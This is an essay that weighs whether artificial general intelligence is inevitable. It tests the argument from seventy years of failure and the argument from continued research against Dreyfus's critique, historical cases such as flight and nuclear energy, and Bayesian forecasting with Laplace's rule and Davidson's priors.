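# Whether AI Is Inevitable: The Arguments from Past Failure and from Continued Research

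## The question and the two arguments

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as using language, reasoning and learning. Since the 1950s, much of that effort has ultimately aimed at a machine that could do all of this as well as a person. People have long disputed whether anyone will ever build one, and two arguments recur. The first is that researchers have tried for some seventy years without success, so such a machine is impossible, or at best improbable. The second is that if such a machine is possible and people keep working on it, they will almost certainly succeed eventually, and AI is in that sense inevitable.

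### Seventy years of attempts

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested that ten people spend two months of the following summer on the subject at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. For the summer, they hoped more modestly for a "significant advance" on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. Even that was bold, because the world then had only a handful of digital computers, none with more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) points out in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

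The British mathematician Alan Turing had already put a date on a narrower goal. Turing (1950) described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes. The forecast covered only five-minute conversations, though people often remember it as a forecast of thinking machines by 2000. Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing gave BBC listeners a longer estimate in 1952 for a contest with no questions barred. He said it would be "at least 100 years", which means 2052 at the earliest, before a machine stood a chance.

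Others expected AI sooner. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, said in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, though in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic edge in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Minsky denied making the most notorious prediction, a 1970 magazine quotation predicting average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original sources and concluded that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real, though later writers commonly exaggerate it.

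Not everyone in the field shared the optimists' dates. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27 percent expected adult human-level systems within twenty years. The largest group, 42 percent, expected them to take more than fifty years, and by 2022 this group had been proved right. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* uses the survey to reject the idea that researchers have said "twenty years" every year since Dartmouth. However, when Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 dated forecasts, the most common answer among both experts and amateurs was 15 to 25 years ahead.

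AI research has gone through two main periods of disappointment, which researchers call AI winters. In 1966 an advisory committee found no prospect of machine translation for general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. The British government used the 1973 Lighthill report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. Funding returned in the early 1980s for "expert systems", programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions in one narrow field, but confidence collapsed again late in the decade.

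Brooks sees these decades as one long failed attempt at human-level AI, because he thinks general intelligence was always the goal, even when the daily work was narrow. Muehlhauser sees the 1980s boom as mostly commercial, and found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI even as a medium-term possibility. Both may be right, since researchers can keep an ambition for decades while working on something else. But the best-known expert system of the 1980s helped a computer manufacturer configure its orders, and the slump that followed such programs is poor evidence about whether anyone can build a general intelligence.

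### What would count as achieving AI

The goal is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. A program that only plays chess is not an AGI, however well it plays. An AGI need not be able to do physical work such as laying bricks. In both arguments, "achieving AI" means achieving AGI.

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson 2021), a forecasting report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, adds a condition to the plain definition: the programs must do the work for no more money than a human would need. A machine that matched a good lawyer at ten times the lawyer's fee would meet the plain definition but not Davidson's. The condition makes AGI harder to achieve and ties it to the point at which employers would have a reason to use it. Davidson counts a collection of narrower systems that jointly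 cover all the tasks as AGI, as well as a single artificial mind.

In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2022) defines success differently. For Rapaport, AI succeeds to the extent that it shows cognition to be computable, and succeeds completely if it shows this for all of cognition. Cognition is computable if there is an algorithm for it, a finite procedure that a computer could carry out. This is a theoretical result, and it does not guarantee a working machine "in our lifetime, or even before the heat death of the universe". A machine that behaved as people do across every cognitive task would be about the best possible evidence that cognition is computable, but showing this might not give engineers anything they could build.

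The phrase "as well as a person" is imprecise, and several recent writers have criticized it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, and that there is no agreed list of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Others have tried to make the phrase more precise. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) choose a "well-educated adult" as the standard, give AI systems the kinds of tests psychologists give people, and report a score from 0 to 100 percent. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind divide general intelligence into ten faculties and propose measuring each.

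The objections are fair, but they matter only for borderline cases. A machine that could replace any office worker would meet every version of the definition, and the chess computers of the 1990s would meet none. Recent systems fall in between. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems in the 2025 study did not reach the level of a well-educated adult because, though very strong in knowledge, they were severely weak in other areas, notably in storing long-term memories. Whether their successors have reached that level is a separate dispute.

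Consciousness is a separate question. Philosophers often follow Ned Block in distinguishing two senses of the word. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to be in pain or to see red. A machine that matched people at cognitive tasks would need something that functioned like access consciousness. It might or might not have experiences, and the definition of AGI neither requires them nor rules them out. Turing held a similar view in 1950. He accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but thought we could find out whether a machine could do well in the imitation game without solving it. Consciousness matters only for the computability target, because Rapaport counts it as part of cognition, and he grants that experience has so far proved difficult to compute.

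### Four questions in one

"Is AI inevitable?" runs together at least four questions, and a sensible person can answer yes to some of them and no to others.

*Is it possible in principle?* It is if no law of logic, mathematics or physics rules it out.

*Is it feasible in practice?* That is, could people with finite time, money, knowledge and skill actually do it? Something can be possible in principle but far from feasible, and Rapaport's example is chess. A perfect way to play exists, just as it does for tic-tac-toe. All the possible games of tic-tac-toe fit on a sheet of paper, but a full chart of the possible games of chess would take more space and time than the universe contains, so no computer will ever play perfect chess that way. Rapaport suspects that full human-level cognition is at least as complex as chess, and that engineers may have to settle for something nearly perfect. This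 is less of a worry for AGI than it sounds, because AGI only has to match people, who don't play perfect chess either.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth proposers, made the same distinction in a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser reproduces. Shannon said that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. But the imitation might run far more slowly than the brain, and someone would first have to describe the brain in complete detail, which nobody could do.

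*Will people go on trying?* Rapaport mentions lack of funding as an "obvious but uninteresting" way for AI to fail, and uses the philosopher David Chalmers's term "defeaters" for disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Such obstacles are uninteresting if the subject is what computers can do, but they are central to the claim that AI is bound to arrive, since any one of them could keep a feasible technology from ever existing. They are also why it matters whether "inevitable" means inevitable whatever people do, or only so long as research continues.

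Someone can think AI is very probably possible and still not expect it in their lifetime. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said in 1977 that it would take conceptual breakthroughs and "five to 500 years". He was confident that AI would arrive but gave almost no indication of when. Davidson's central calculation starts from a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, yet it gives only a 20 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2100, based on how much effort goes into research and the fact that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020.

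### The arguments in numbered form

The argument from the absence of prior success goes like this:

1. For decades, researchers have tried to build AI that matches people at virtually any cognitive task.
2. They have not succeeded.
3. What people have tried to do for so long without success, they cannot do.
4. Therefore, people cannot achieve AI.

The argument depends on premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims, and their details can be disputed, but a conclusion about what cannot happen doesn't follow from history alone. A more cautious version replaces "cannot" with "probably never will" in premise 3 and the conclusion. Brooks reviewed the same record in 2018 and drew the milder lesson that the goal is very hard.

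This style of reasoning is older than the field of AI. Turing thought most claims that "no machine will ever do X" came from people who had seen thousands of machines, each good for one limited purpose, and concluded that all machines must be limited in this way. Rapaport finds similar reasoning in the work of two recent critics of AI, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. In Rapaport's reconstruction, they list the difficult things a computer would have to do to converse like a person, list the known mathematical and computational methods, observe that none of these methods is adequate, and conclude that the task is impossible. Their evidence is a survey of methods, while the argument above appeals to years of effort, but both arguments have the same gap. To close it, Landgrebe and Smith would need to add the premise that no other methods can exist.

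The argument from continued research has the same shape:

1. AI is possible.
2. Research on AI will go on.
3. Enough research achieves whatever is possible.
4. Therefore, people will almost certainly achieve AI eventually.

This argument also depends mainly on premise 3, and whether that premise is believable depends on what "possible" means. If it means possible in principle, premise 1 is fairly easy to defend; Rapaport's whole case is that nobody knows of a logical or mathematical reason why AI should fail. But premise 3 is then false as it stands, because perfect chess is possible in principle and no research programme will ever deliver it. If "possible" means feasible in practice, premise 3 is much more plausible, but premise 1 then means that people with limited time and money could build an AGI, which is a large part of what the sceptic doubts. The argument works only if "possible"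 has the same meaning throughout, and it is easy to defend premise 1 in the first sense and premise 3 in the second without noticing the switch.

The two conclusions cannot both be true, but both may be false. People might be able to build AI and still not build it, because they lose interest, ban it, or spend the next thousand years on the wrong approach.

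## From "it has not been done" to "it cannot be done"

Rapaport thinks that every argument of the type "AI will fail because it is too hard" has the structure he found in Landgrebe and Smith. Step by step, it runs:

1. To pass a conversational test like Turing's, a computer would have to do certain very difficult things.
2. Mathematicians and computer scientists now know certain methods for tackling such things.
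3. None of those methods is good enough.
4. Therefore, no computer can pass the test.

Rapaport accepts the first two steps and, for the sake of argument, the third. The conclusion in step 4 still doesn't follow, because it also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. The missing premise, which Rapaport numbers 3.5, is that no other methods can exist. He sees no reason to believe it.

His example is physics before the calculus. A planet's speed and direction change constantly, as does the Sun's pull on it. Early seventeenth-century mathematics worked well for steady speeds and fixed shapes, but it had no general way to handle a quantity whose rate of change was itself changing. A physicist of the time could have listed what a theory of the planets had to explain, found all the known mathematics inadequate, and concluded that nobody would ever understand why planets move as they do.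 Steps 1 to 3 would have been true. Then Newton and Leibniz independently invented the calculus, which deals with this kind of continuous change.

The argument is better than this example makes it look, because step 3.5 doesn't have to be certain. Someone who has searched every room for a lost key has good reason to think it isn't in the house. Similarly, if able people have looked for new methods for decades and found none, that is some reason to think there are none within reach. A sceptic can also try to explain why the known methods fail. If they all fail for one reason that would apply to any method, step 3.5 is no longer a guess. Landgrebe and Smith attempt this in a separate argument about complex systems.

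Without such support, the argument shows only that its author can't see how to do the thing, which Rapaport calls "merely autobiographical". He points out that the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith starts from much the same difficulties as Landgrebe and Barry Smith but concludes that researchers will have to develop new methods. The difficulties alone don't favour either conclusion.

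### Dreyfus's attempt to supply the missing step

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) wrote for the RAND Corporation, is the best-known attempt to argue from AI's early troubles that AI has limits. Dreyfus saw much the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, with quick gains on easy tasks followed by a stall. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and had mainly learned how complicated grammar and meaning are. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 the chess program he had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

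Dreyfus did not think this record was enough. He wrote that proving the difficulties were more than temporary would require showing that machines have built-in limits that people don't share. So he described three things people do that, he argued, no digital computer could. People take in a great deal at the edge of attention without examining each item, tell what is essential in a problem from what is not, and tolerate ambiguity until they need to resolve it.

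His example of the first is betting on horses. Age, jockey and past form usually decide a race, but occasionally the result depends on something else, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A person keeps such possibilities in the background and notices when one matters. Dreyfus thought a computer must either examine every possibly relevant fact and never finish, or rule some out in advance and sometimes miss the one that decides the race. He saw a similar problem in language. The meaning of each word depends on the words around it, and their meanings depend on it in return, so a machine that must fix every meaning exactly has no word it can start with.

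From this he predicted what computers would and wouldn't be able to do. They could manage checkers, simple logic and word-by-word translation, but would make only limited progress in chess and go. Riddles, real translation and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns would require machines of "an entirely different sort".

This is a much better argument than the bare appeal to failure, because it gives a reason why new programs should fail like the old ones. But that reason depends on how computers must handle facts, which Dreyfus inferred from the programs of his day. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identified this gap in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), an often abusive reply. He complained that when one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution. Dreyfus wrote, for instance, as if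 a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking the entries one by one. Papert also noted that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the machines of the 1950s had reached their limit, that would leave open what a machine with a million times their capacity could do.

### What became of his predictions

A chess program had beaten Dreyfus by the time Papert wrote. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and a program beat one of the best go players in 2016. Simon's date was wrong by thirty years, but Dreyfus had written that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. His predictions about everyday abilities failed too. Digital computers now translate ordinary prose, solve riddles and recognise faces in poor photographs, all work that he had claimed needed a different kind of machine.

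Rapaport partly defends Dreyfus, whose target was the dominant approach of the time, in which programmers wrote explicit logical rules for the computer to follow. Dreyfus may have been right "to some extent" about that approach. The methods that later succeeded were mostly artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of a very large number of connections. In a trained network, many weak influences affect the result at once, which is close to what Dreyfus said people do. The network doesn't check each fact about the horse in turn to see whether it matters. Even the programmers often can't say what patterns the network has found, just as people often can't explain how they recognise a face.

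However, the defence makes Dreyfus's claim narrower than it was. His argument was about digital computers in general, and *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) reads his criticism as covering the perceptron, a neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had built in the late 1950s. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished a school of AI based on logic from one based on statistics and modelled on the brain. The 1965 paper alone gave readers little reason to expect more from the second school than from the first.

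In the paper, Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. He thought this didn't help in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take "a prohibitive amount of time". So part of his case depended on the knowledge and computers of 1965, and both have changed. Researchers also found that they didn't need to solve the brain's equations, because much cruder networks, trained on enough data, could do many of the same tasks.

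### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

Dreyfus's most lasting contribution is about what counts as progress. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined it as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress towards a flight to the Moon. The climber would have been a few metres closer, but he could never have reached the Moon by climbing trees.

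Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and he gave a history of it in 2012. The fallacy is to assume that a continuous path leads to AI, so any improvement in a program, however small, is a step along it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) finds this assumption in the publicity for one system after another. Deep Blue was hailed as the "first step of an AI revolution", and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence".

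Pointing out the fallacy seriously undermines the inference from recent gains to inevitable success, but it gives much less support to the claim that AI is impossible. Climbing trees was no way to reach the Moon, yet people later got there by rocket. In 2012 Dreyfus went further and said there was no reason to think AI was even possible, but the lack of such a reason gives little support to the claim that it is impossible.

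It is also hard for researchers to tell at the time whether they are climbing a tree to reach the Moon. Dreyfus suggested that the climber would have done better to come down and discover fire and the wheel, but neither discovery brings anyone physically closer to the Moon. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, which uses Mount Everest in place of the tree, also warns of the opposite mistake of struggling directly with the real problem when work on neighbouring problems would uncover what is needed to solve it.

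Whether a method that works on one task also works on others is a better test than distance. Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else, and its search through possible moves was little help with language. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and write simple programs without a separate design for each. That doesn't prove that language models lead to AGI, but it makes them harder to dismiss as another method that can't get there.

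Around 2020, Brooks gave a more elaborate version of the Moon comparison in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to early flight in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to the arrival of an engine light enough for aircraft. He expects deep learning to change the world as much as aircraft did. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no improvement to an aircraft will make possible. That requires rockets, which work on different principles, and in his view nobody has yet invented the equivalent for AI.

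Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, gravity at the surface would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't reach orbit. On a still larger planet, they might never work. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have said whether such rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the pull of the Earth. He thinks we are in the same position with AI now.

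Brooks admits that he held these beliefs first and looked for an analogy afterwards, so the analogy explains his view but adds no evidence for it. It also assumes the point in dispute. An aircraft can't fly to the Moon because its wings and engines need air, and the air runs out. Nobody has an equally clear account of what deep learning lacks. A reader commenting on Brooks's post objected that there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, while there are many useful partial achievements between today's AI and human-level AI. The reader suggested a comparison with the synthesis of organic molecules, which people once thought required a vital force and which chemists mastered bit by bit. At most, Brooks's analogy supports the conclusion that present methods will not be enough. He treats human-level AI as possible but a long way off.

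### Flight and nuclear energy

The history of actual flight is less favourable to sceptics. On 22 October 1903, two weeks after a well-funded attempt by Samuel Langley ended in the Potomac river, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb published a magazine article on the prospects of the flying machine. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later. Newcomb's best-known verdict appears in a chapter of *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, his 1906 collection of reprinted popular essays. He thought it as well demonstrated as any physical fact that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. According to his preface, the chapter comes mainly from the 1903 article and partly from another magazine.

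Newcomb reasoned partly from past failure. An aeroplane stays up only because it is moving, so he asked how the pilot could slow down and land. He called the difficulty insurmountable partly because of "the failure of all attempts to surmount it". He also stated a general rule that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover something their predecessors had no idea of.

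Yet he did not make the mistake that Rapaport describes. He limited his claim to known means, and said that a material a hundred times as strong as steel, together with some new force, might make flight possible. His error was in step 3, since the known means were enough. The Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. When Newcomb discussed engines, he considered steam and electricity, though petrol engines were already driving cars. A sceptic who surveys known methods can overlook one of them, or overlook what several can do together, and so be wrong even if nothing new is invented.

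Newcomb also appealed to a law of nature. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so large machines should be worse than small ones. The law is true, but it applies only if the builder enlarges a design without otherwise changing it. Newcomb conceded that Alexander Graham Bell had pointed this out. The law therefore limits one way of building large machines, though it can look like a reason they can't be built at all.

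Nuclear energy fits Rapaport's form more closely. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s account of the meeting, reports his warning that hopes of getting power from the transformation of atoms were "the merest moonshine". Those are the reporter's words, and newspapers printed other versions. In the text his biographer later published, Rutherford says that nobody could control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale, and that he believed people were "not likely ever" to do so.

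The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. By his own later account, he was crossing a street when he thought of a way around the problem. If some element split when it absorbed one neutron and gave off two, each split could set off others, and a large enough mass would sustain the reaction. Historians dispute when this happened, but Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in the spring of 1934. He did not know which element would work. His first candidate, beryllium, was wrong, and had looked promising only because the published mass of helium was inaccurate. The physicists he approached were not interested. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942.

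Rutherford had good grounds to doubt the methods he knew, since firing particles at atoms returned far less energy than the equipment used. His mistake was to say "ever", which extended that doubt to all methods. His case counts against concluding that something is impossible because known methods can't do it. It has little bearing on whether decades of fruitless work justify the same conclusion, because hardly anyone had seriously tried to get power from the nucleus.

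### Alchemy, perpetual motion and fusion

Alchemists failed for centuries, and Dreyfus named his paper after them. They had early successes, such as extracting mercury from what looked like dirt, and kept trying to turn lead into gold long after they should have stopped. They failed because chemical reactions rearrange the outer electrons of atoms, while the nucleus determines which element an atom belongs to. In 1919 Rutherford found that fast particles fired into nitrogen could change its nuclei, and *Atomic Transmutation* explains how this turned nitrogen into a form of oxygen. Dreyfus himself noted that physicists eventually made gold from lead, once they moved from chemistry to the nucleus.

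The failure of the alchemists was therefore excellent evidence about one kind of method. After several hundred years, it was reasonable to conclude that no mixing, heating or distilling would produce gold. It was very poor evidence about the goal, because nobody before the twentieth century could have tried a method of the kind that worked. Dreyfus could fairly use alchemy as a warning against rule-based programs. It doesn't support a limit on machines in general. (It doesn't show that every old ambition is worth pursuing, either. Gold from a particle accelerator costs far more than gold from a mine.)

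Sceptics need the comparison with perpetual motion. Barry Smith told Rapaport that Brian Cantwell Smith's faith in new methods was like believing in perpetual motion machines. Rapaport replied that there are independent arguments against perpetual motion, and that whether there are any against AI is exactly what is in dispute.

The independent argument comes from physics. A machine that did useful work forever with no supply of energy would break the law that energy can't come from nothing. A machine that ran by taking heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turning it entirely into work would break the second law of thermodynamics. These laws exclude every design, including those nobody has drawn yet, so they supply what step 3.5 requires. Newcomb's other comparison, squaring the circle, is similar. Mathematicians gave up because they had a proof that it couldn't be done with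 ruler and compass.

The Paris Academy of Sciences, however, stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775, about seventy years before physicists stated the conservation of energy in general form. When Hermann von Helmholtz stated it in 1847, he started from the premise that perpetual motion is impossible, so repeated failure was part of the evidence for the law. But the law was more than a record of failure, because it also correctly predicted how heat, motion and electricity convert into one another in experiments that had nothing to do with perpetual motion.

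Nobody has found a comparable law about thought. The human brain is also a working example of general intelligence, while perpetual motion has no working example. Newcomb argued correctly that birds don't prove that people can fly, and the brain likewise doesn't prove that engineers can build an AGI. But the brain does show that no law of physics forbids a physical thing from being intelligent, so a sceptic has to find some other obstacle that applies to machines and not to brains.

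Fusion power is probably the nearest parallel to AI as it stood for most of its history. Researchers have tried since the 1950s to generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei. The Sun shows that fusion is possible, and hydrogen bombs show that people can bring it about. In December 2022 a laboratory in California got about 1.5 times as much energy out of a fuel pellet as its lasers delivered to it, though the lasers drew roughly a hundred times the pellet's output from the grid. Fusion still doesn't supply commercial electricity. Seventy years of missed forecasts are good evidence that fusion power is hard and that its advocates are optimists, but weak evidence that it can't be done, because the measured results have improved enormously. Fusion researchers can also measure how far they have to go by the ratio of energy out to energy in, while AI researchers have never agreed on a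 measure of their own progress.

### Which cases people remember

Examples like these are easy to misuse because people remember the inventions that worked, such as aircraft and reactors, and the experts who wrongly doubted them. An idea that engineers tried for twenty years and dropped usually leaves a few patents but no popular history. In the chapter where he doubted the aeroplane, Newcomb also dismissed a proposal to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin shell, because no known substance could withstand the pressure. More than a century later, nobody flies in such a balloon, and hardly anyone quotes his prediction.

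The bias can favour the sceptic too. A list of things people have long tried and failed to do leaves out everything they eventually managed. Flight was on that list for centuries, until 1903. A fair comparison would start with everything competent engineers were attempting in, for example, 1900 and follow each project to its end, whether or not it became famous.

The handful of cases above is not a sample of that kind, so it can't show how often long efforts succeed. But premise 3 of the argument from the absence of prior success, that long failure means impossibility, allows no exceptions, so a single counterexample such as flight refutes it. Flight does not refute the more cautious premise that long failure probably means impossibility.

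### When failure is good evidence

Whether the cautious version holds in a given case depends on how likely people were to succeed if the thing was possible. If we search every room thoroughly and don't find a key, we have good reason to think it isn't in the house, but we learn little from checking one drawer. Probability theory can quantify this difference, but several conditions determine whether the failure is strong evidence.

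Past failure is evidence that something cannot be done only if people have made a serious effort to do it. Before 1933 almost nobody was trying to build a nuclear reactor, so the lack of one was not evidence that it was impossible. The seventy years of AI research include long stretches of work on narrow programs.

They must also have had adequate resources. A correct method can still fail on equipment that is too weak for it, which is why Papert objected to judging all computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade. Neural networks, for example, existed in the 1950s but needed far more computing power and data to show what they could do.

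For past failures to show that something cannot be done, the methods must have been varied. A thousand alchemists with a thousand recipes were all still doing chemistry, so the thousandth failure added almost nothing to what the first few hundred had shown. Failures count for more when the approaches don't share an assumption, because then no single mistake can explain all the failures. For much of its first three decades, AI relied heavily on hand-written rules, so the failures of that period are less independent than their number suggests.

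Finally, there must have been no partial success. The last perpetual motion machines were no nearer to working than the first, as one would expect if the goal was impossible. Fusion experiments, by contrast, have come steadily closer to their goal. But treating any early success as progress toward the final goal is the first-step fallacy, like thinking that climbing a tree is progress toward reaching the moon. Gains are the strongest evidence when they involve the features that make the task hard. For AI, those are the abilities Dreyfus listed as beyond any digital computer, such as translating in context and recognizing distorted patterns, and computers have since acquired them.

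When Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that the boundary was near, AI had been a field for nine years, its computers had very little computing power, and most of its programs shared the assumption he was attacking. Researchers today have much better machines and a wider choice of methods. If they still fall short after another few decades of serious work, that failure will be much stronger evidence against AI than the record Dreyfus had.

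## How much repeated failure should lower confidence

Bayes' rule puts a number on the difference between searching every room for a key and checking one drawer. The rule goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, and it is a formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest with odds. Take the odds on a claim before the evidence came in, and multiply them by this ratio:

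*probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false*

The result is the odds on the claim now.

Suppose we think the key is as likely to be outside the house as inside, so the odds on "outside" are 1 to 1. We then search every room, with a 95 percent chance of finding the key if it is inside, and don't find it. This failure was certain if the key was outside, and had a 5 percent chance of happening if it was inside. The ratio of those probabilities is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, so the odds on "outside" rise to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent. If we had checked only one drawer, with a 2 percent chance of finding the key if it was inside, the ratio would have been 1 ÷ 0.98, and the probability would have risen only from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent.

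The same calculation works for AI. If AI is impossible, meaning that no amount of research would ever produce it, seventy years without success were certain. So the strength of the evidence depends on how likely that failure would be if AI is possible. Effort, computing power and variety of method matter because they affect this probability.

### The rule of succession

To estimate it, we need the annual chance of success, which nobody knows. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace addressed this kind of ignorance by imagining someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. He asked how confident that person should be that it will rise tomorrow. He assumed that the sun has a fixed chance of rising each day and that, before any sunrises are observed, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

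We can treat each year of AI research as a trial in the same way. We drop a marker at random on a line one metre long, and its distance from the left end, in metres, is the annual chance of success. Then each year we drop a pebble at random on the same line. Researchers achieve AI that year if the pebble lands to the left of the marker, and fail otherwise.

After *n* failures in a row, all *n* pebbles lie to the right of the marker, so the marker is the leftmost of *n* + 1 objects. We dropped all of them in the same way, so each was equally likely to end up leftmost, and the chance of *n* straight failures was 1/(*n* + 1). (Calculus gives the same answer, because the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 is 1/(*n* + 1), where *p* is the annual chance of success.) By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + 1 straight failures was 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by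 the first gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that another failure follows *n* failures. The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore 1/(*n* + 2), a result known as the rule of succession.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, compares Laplace's rule with the more obvious method of dividing past successes by past attempts. That method gives a chance of zero for anything nobody has yet invented. Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count.

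Davidson first applies the rule to AI. He counts 64 failures from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 to the end of 2020, which gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of sixteen more failures is 65/81, or about 80 percent, which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He chose 2036 so that he could compare his result with a 2016 estimate by Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, who put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years above 10 percent.

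Davidson then rejects the 20 percent figure because the rule is far too optimistic about the early years. Anyone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Even the ambitious Dartmouth proposers hoped only for a significant advance on part of the problem. The rule ignores the fact, known to everyone before the research began, that very ambitious projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. Its estimate starts so high that 64 failures don't fully correct it.

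The results also depend on the length of each trial, which is arbitrary. With one-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 91 percent. With one-month trials it is 99 percent, and with two-year trials it is 83 percent. The results differ because the rule assigns a 50 percent chance to the first trial, however short that trial is.

Laplace's rule, a common rule of thumb, has the same defect. Under this rule, something that has lasted for a given time has about an even chance of lasting as long again. Davidson's counterexample is someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for another month. We already knew before the building went up that most buildings last much longer than that.

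### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the user change four of its assumptions.

The most important input is the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year of trying. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, while Davidson's central value is 1/300.

The *number of virtual successes* controls how quickly failures reduce that first estimate. The name comes from the imaginary success in Laplace's rule. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance of success on the next trial is

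1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Suppose someone starts with an annual chance of 1/100 and sees a hundred years of failure. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls to 1/110, and with a tenth of one, it falls to 1/1100. Davidson finds the last two reactions unreasonable, because a century of failure should somewhat surprise this person but not astonish them. He prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

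With one virtual success, someone who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/300 is in the same position as someone who started with Laplace's rule and has already seen 298 failures. Another 64 failures reduce the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, whereas 64 failures reduce it from 1/2 to 1/66 for someone just starting with Laplace's rule. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller first thought that rain was as likely as not on any given day, the estimate should drop from 1/2 to 1/12. If the first guess was 1/50, it should drop only to 1/60.

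The *start date* is the point from which failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but also tries 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he thinks the brain has. Someone could also argue for starting at 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. If each of those years counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2 percent. But technology advanced much more slowly in the ancient world than it does now. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technical progress, all the millennia before 1956 amount to between about 140 and 220 modern years.

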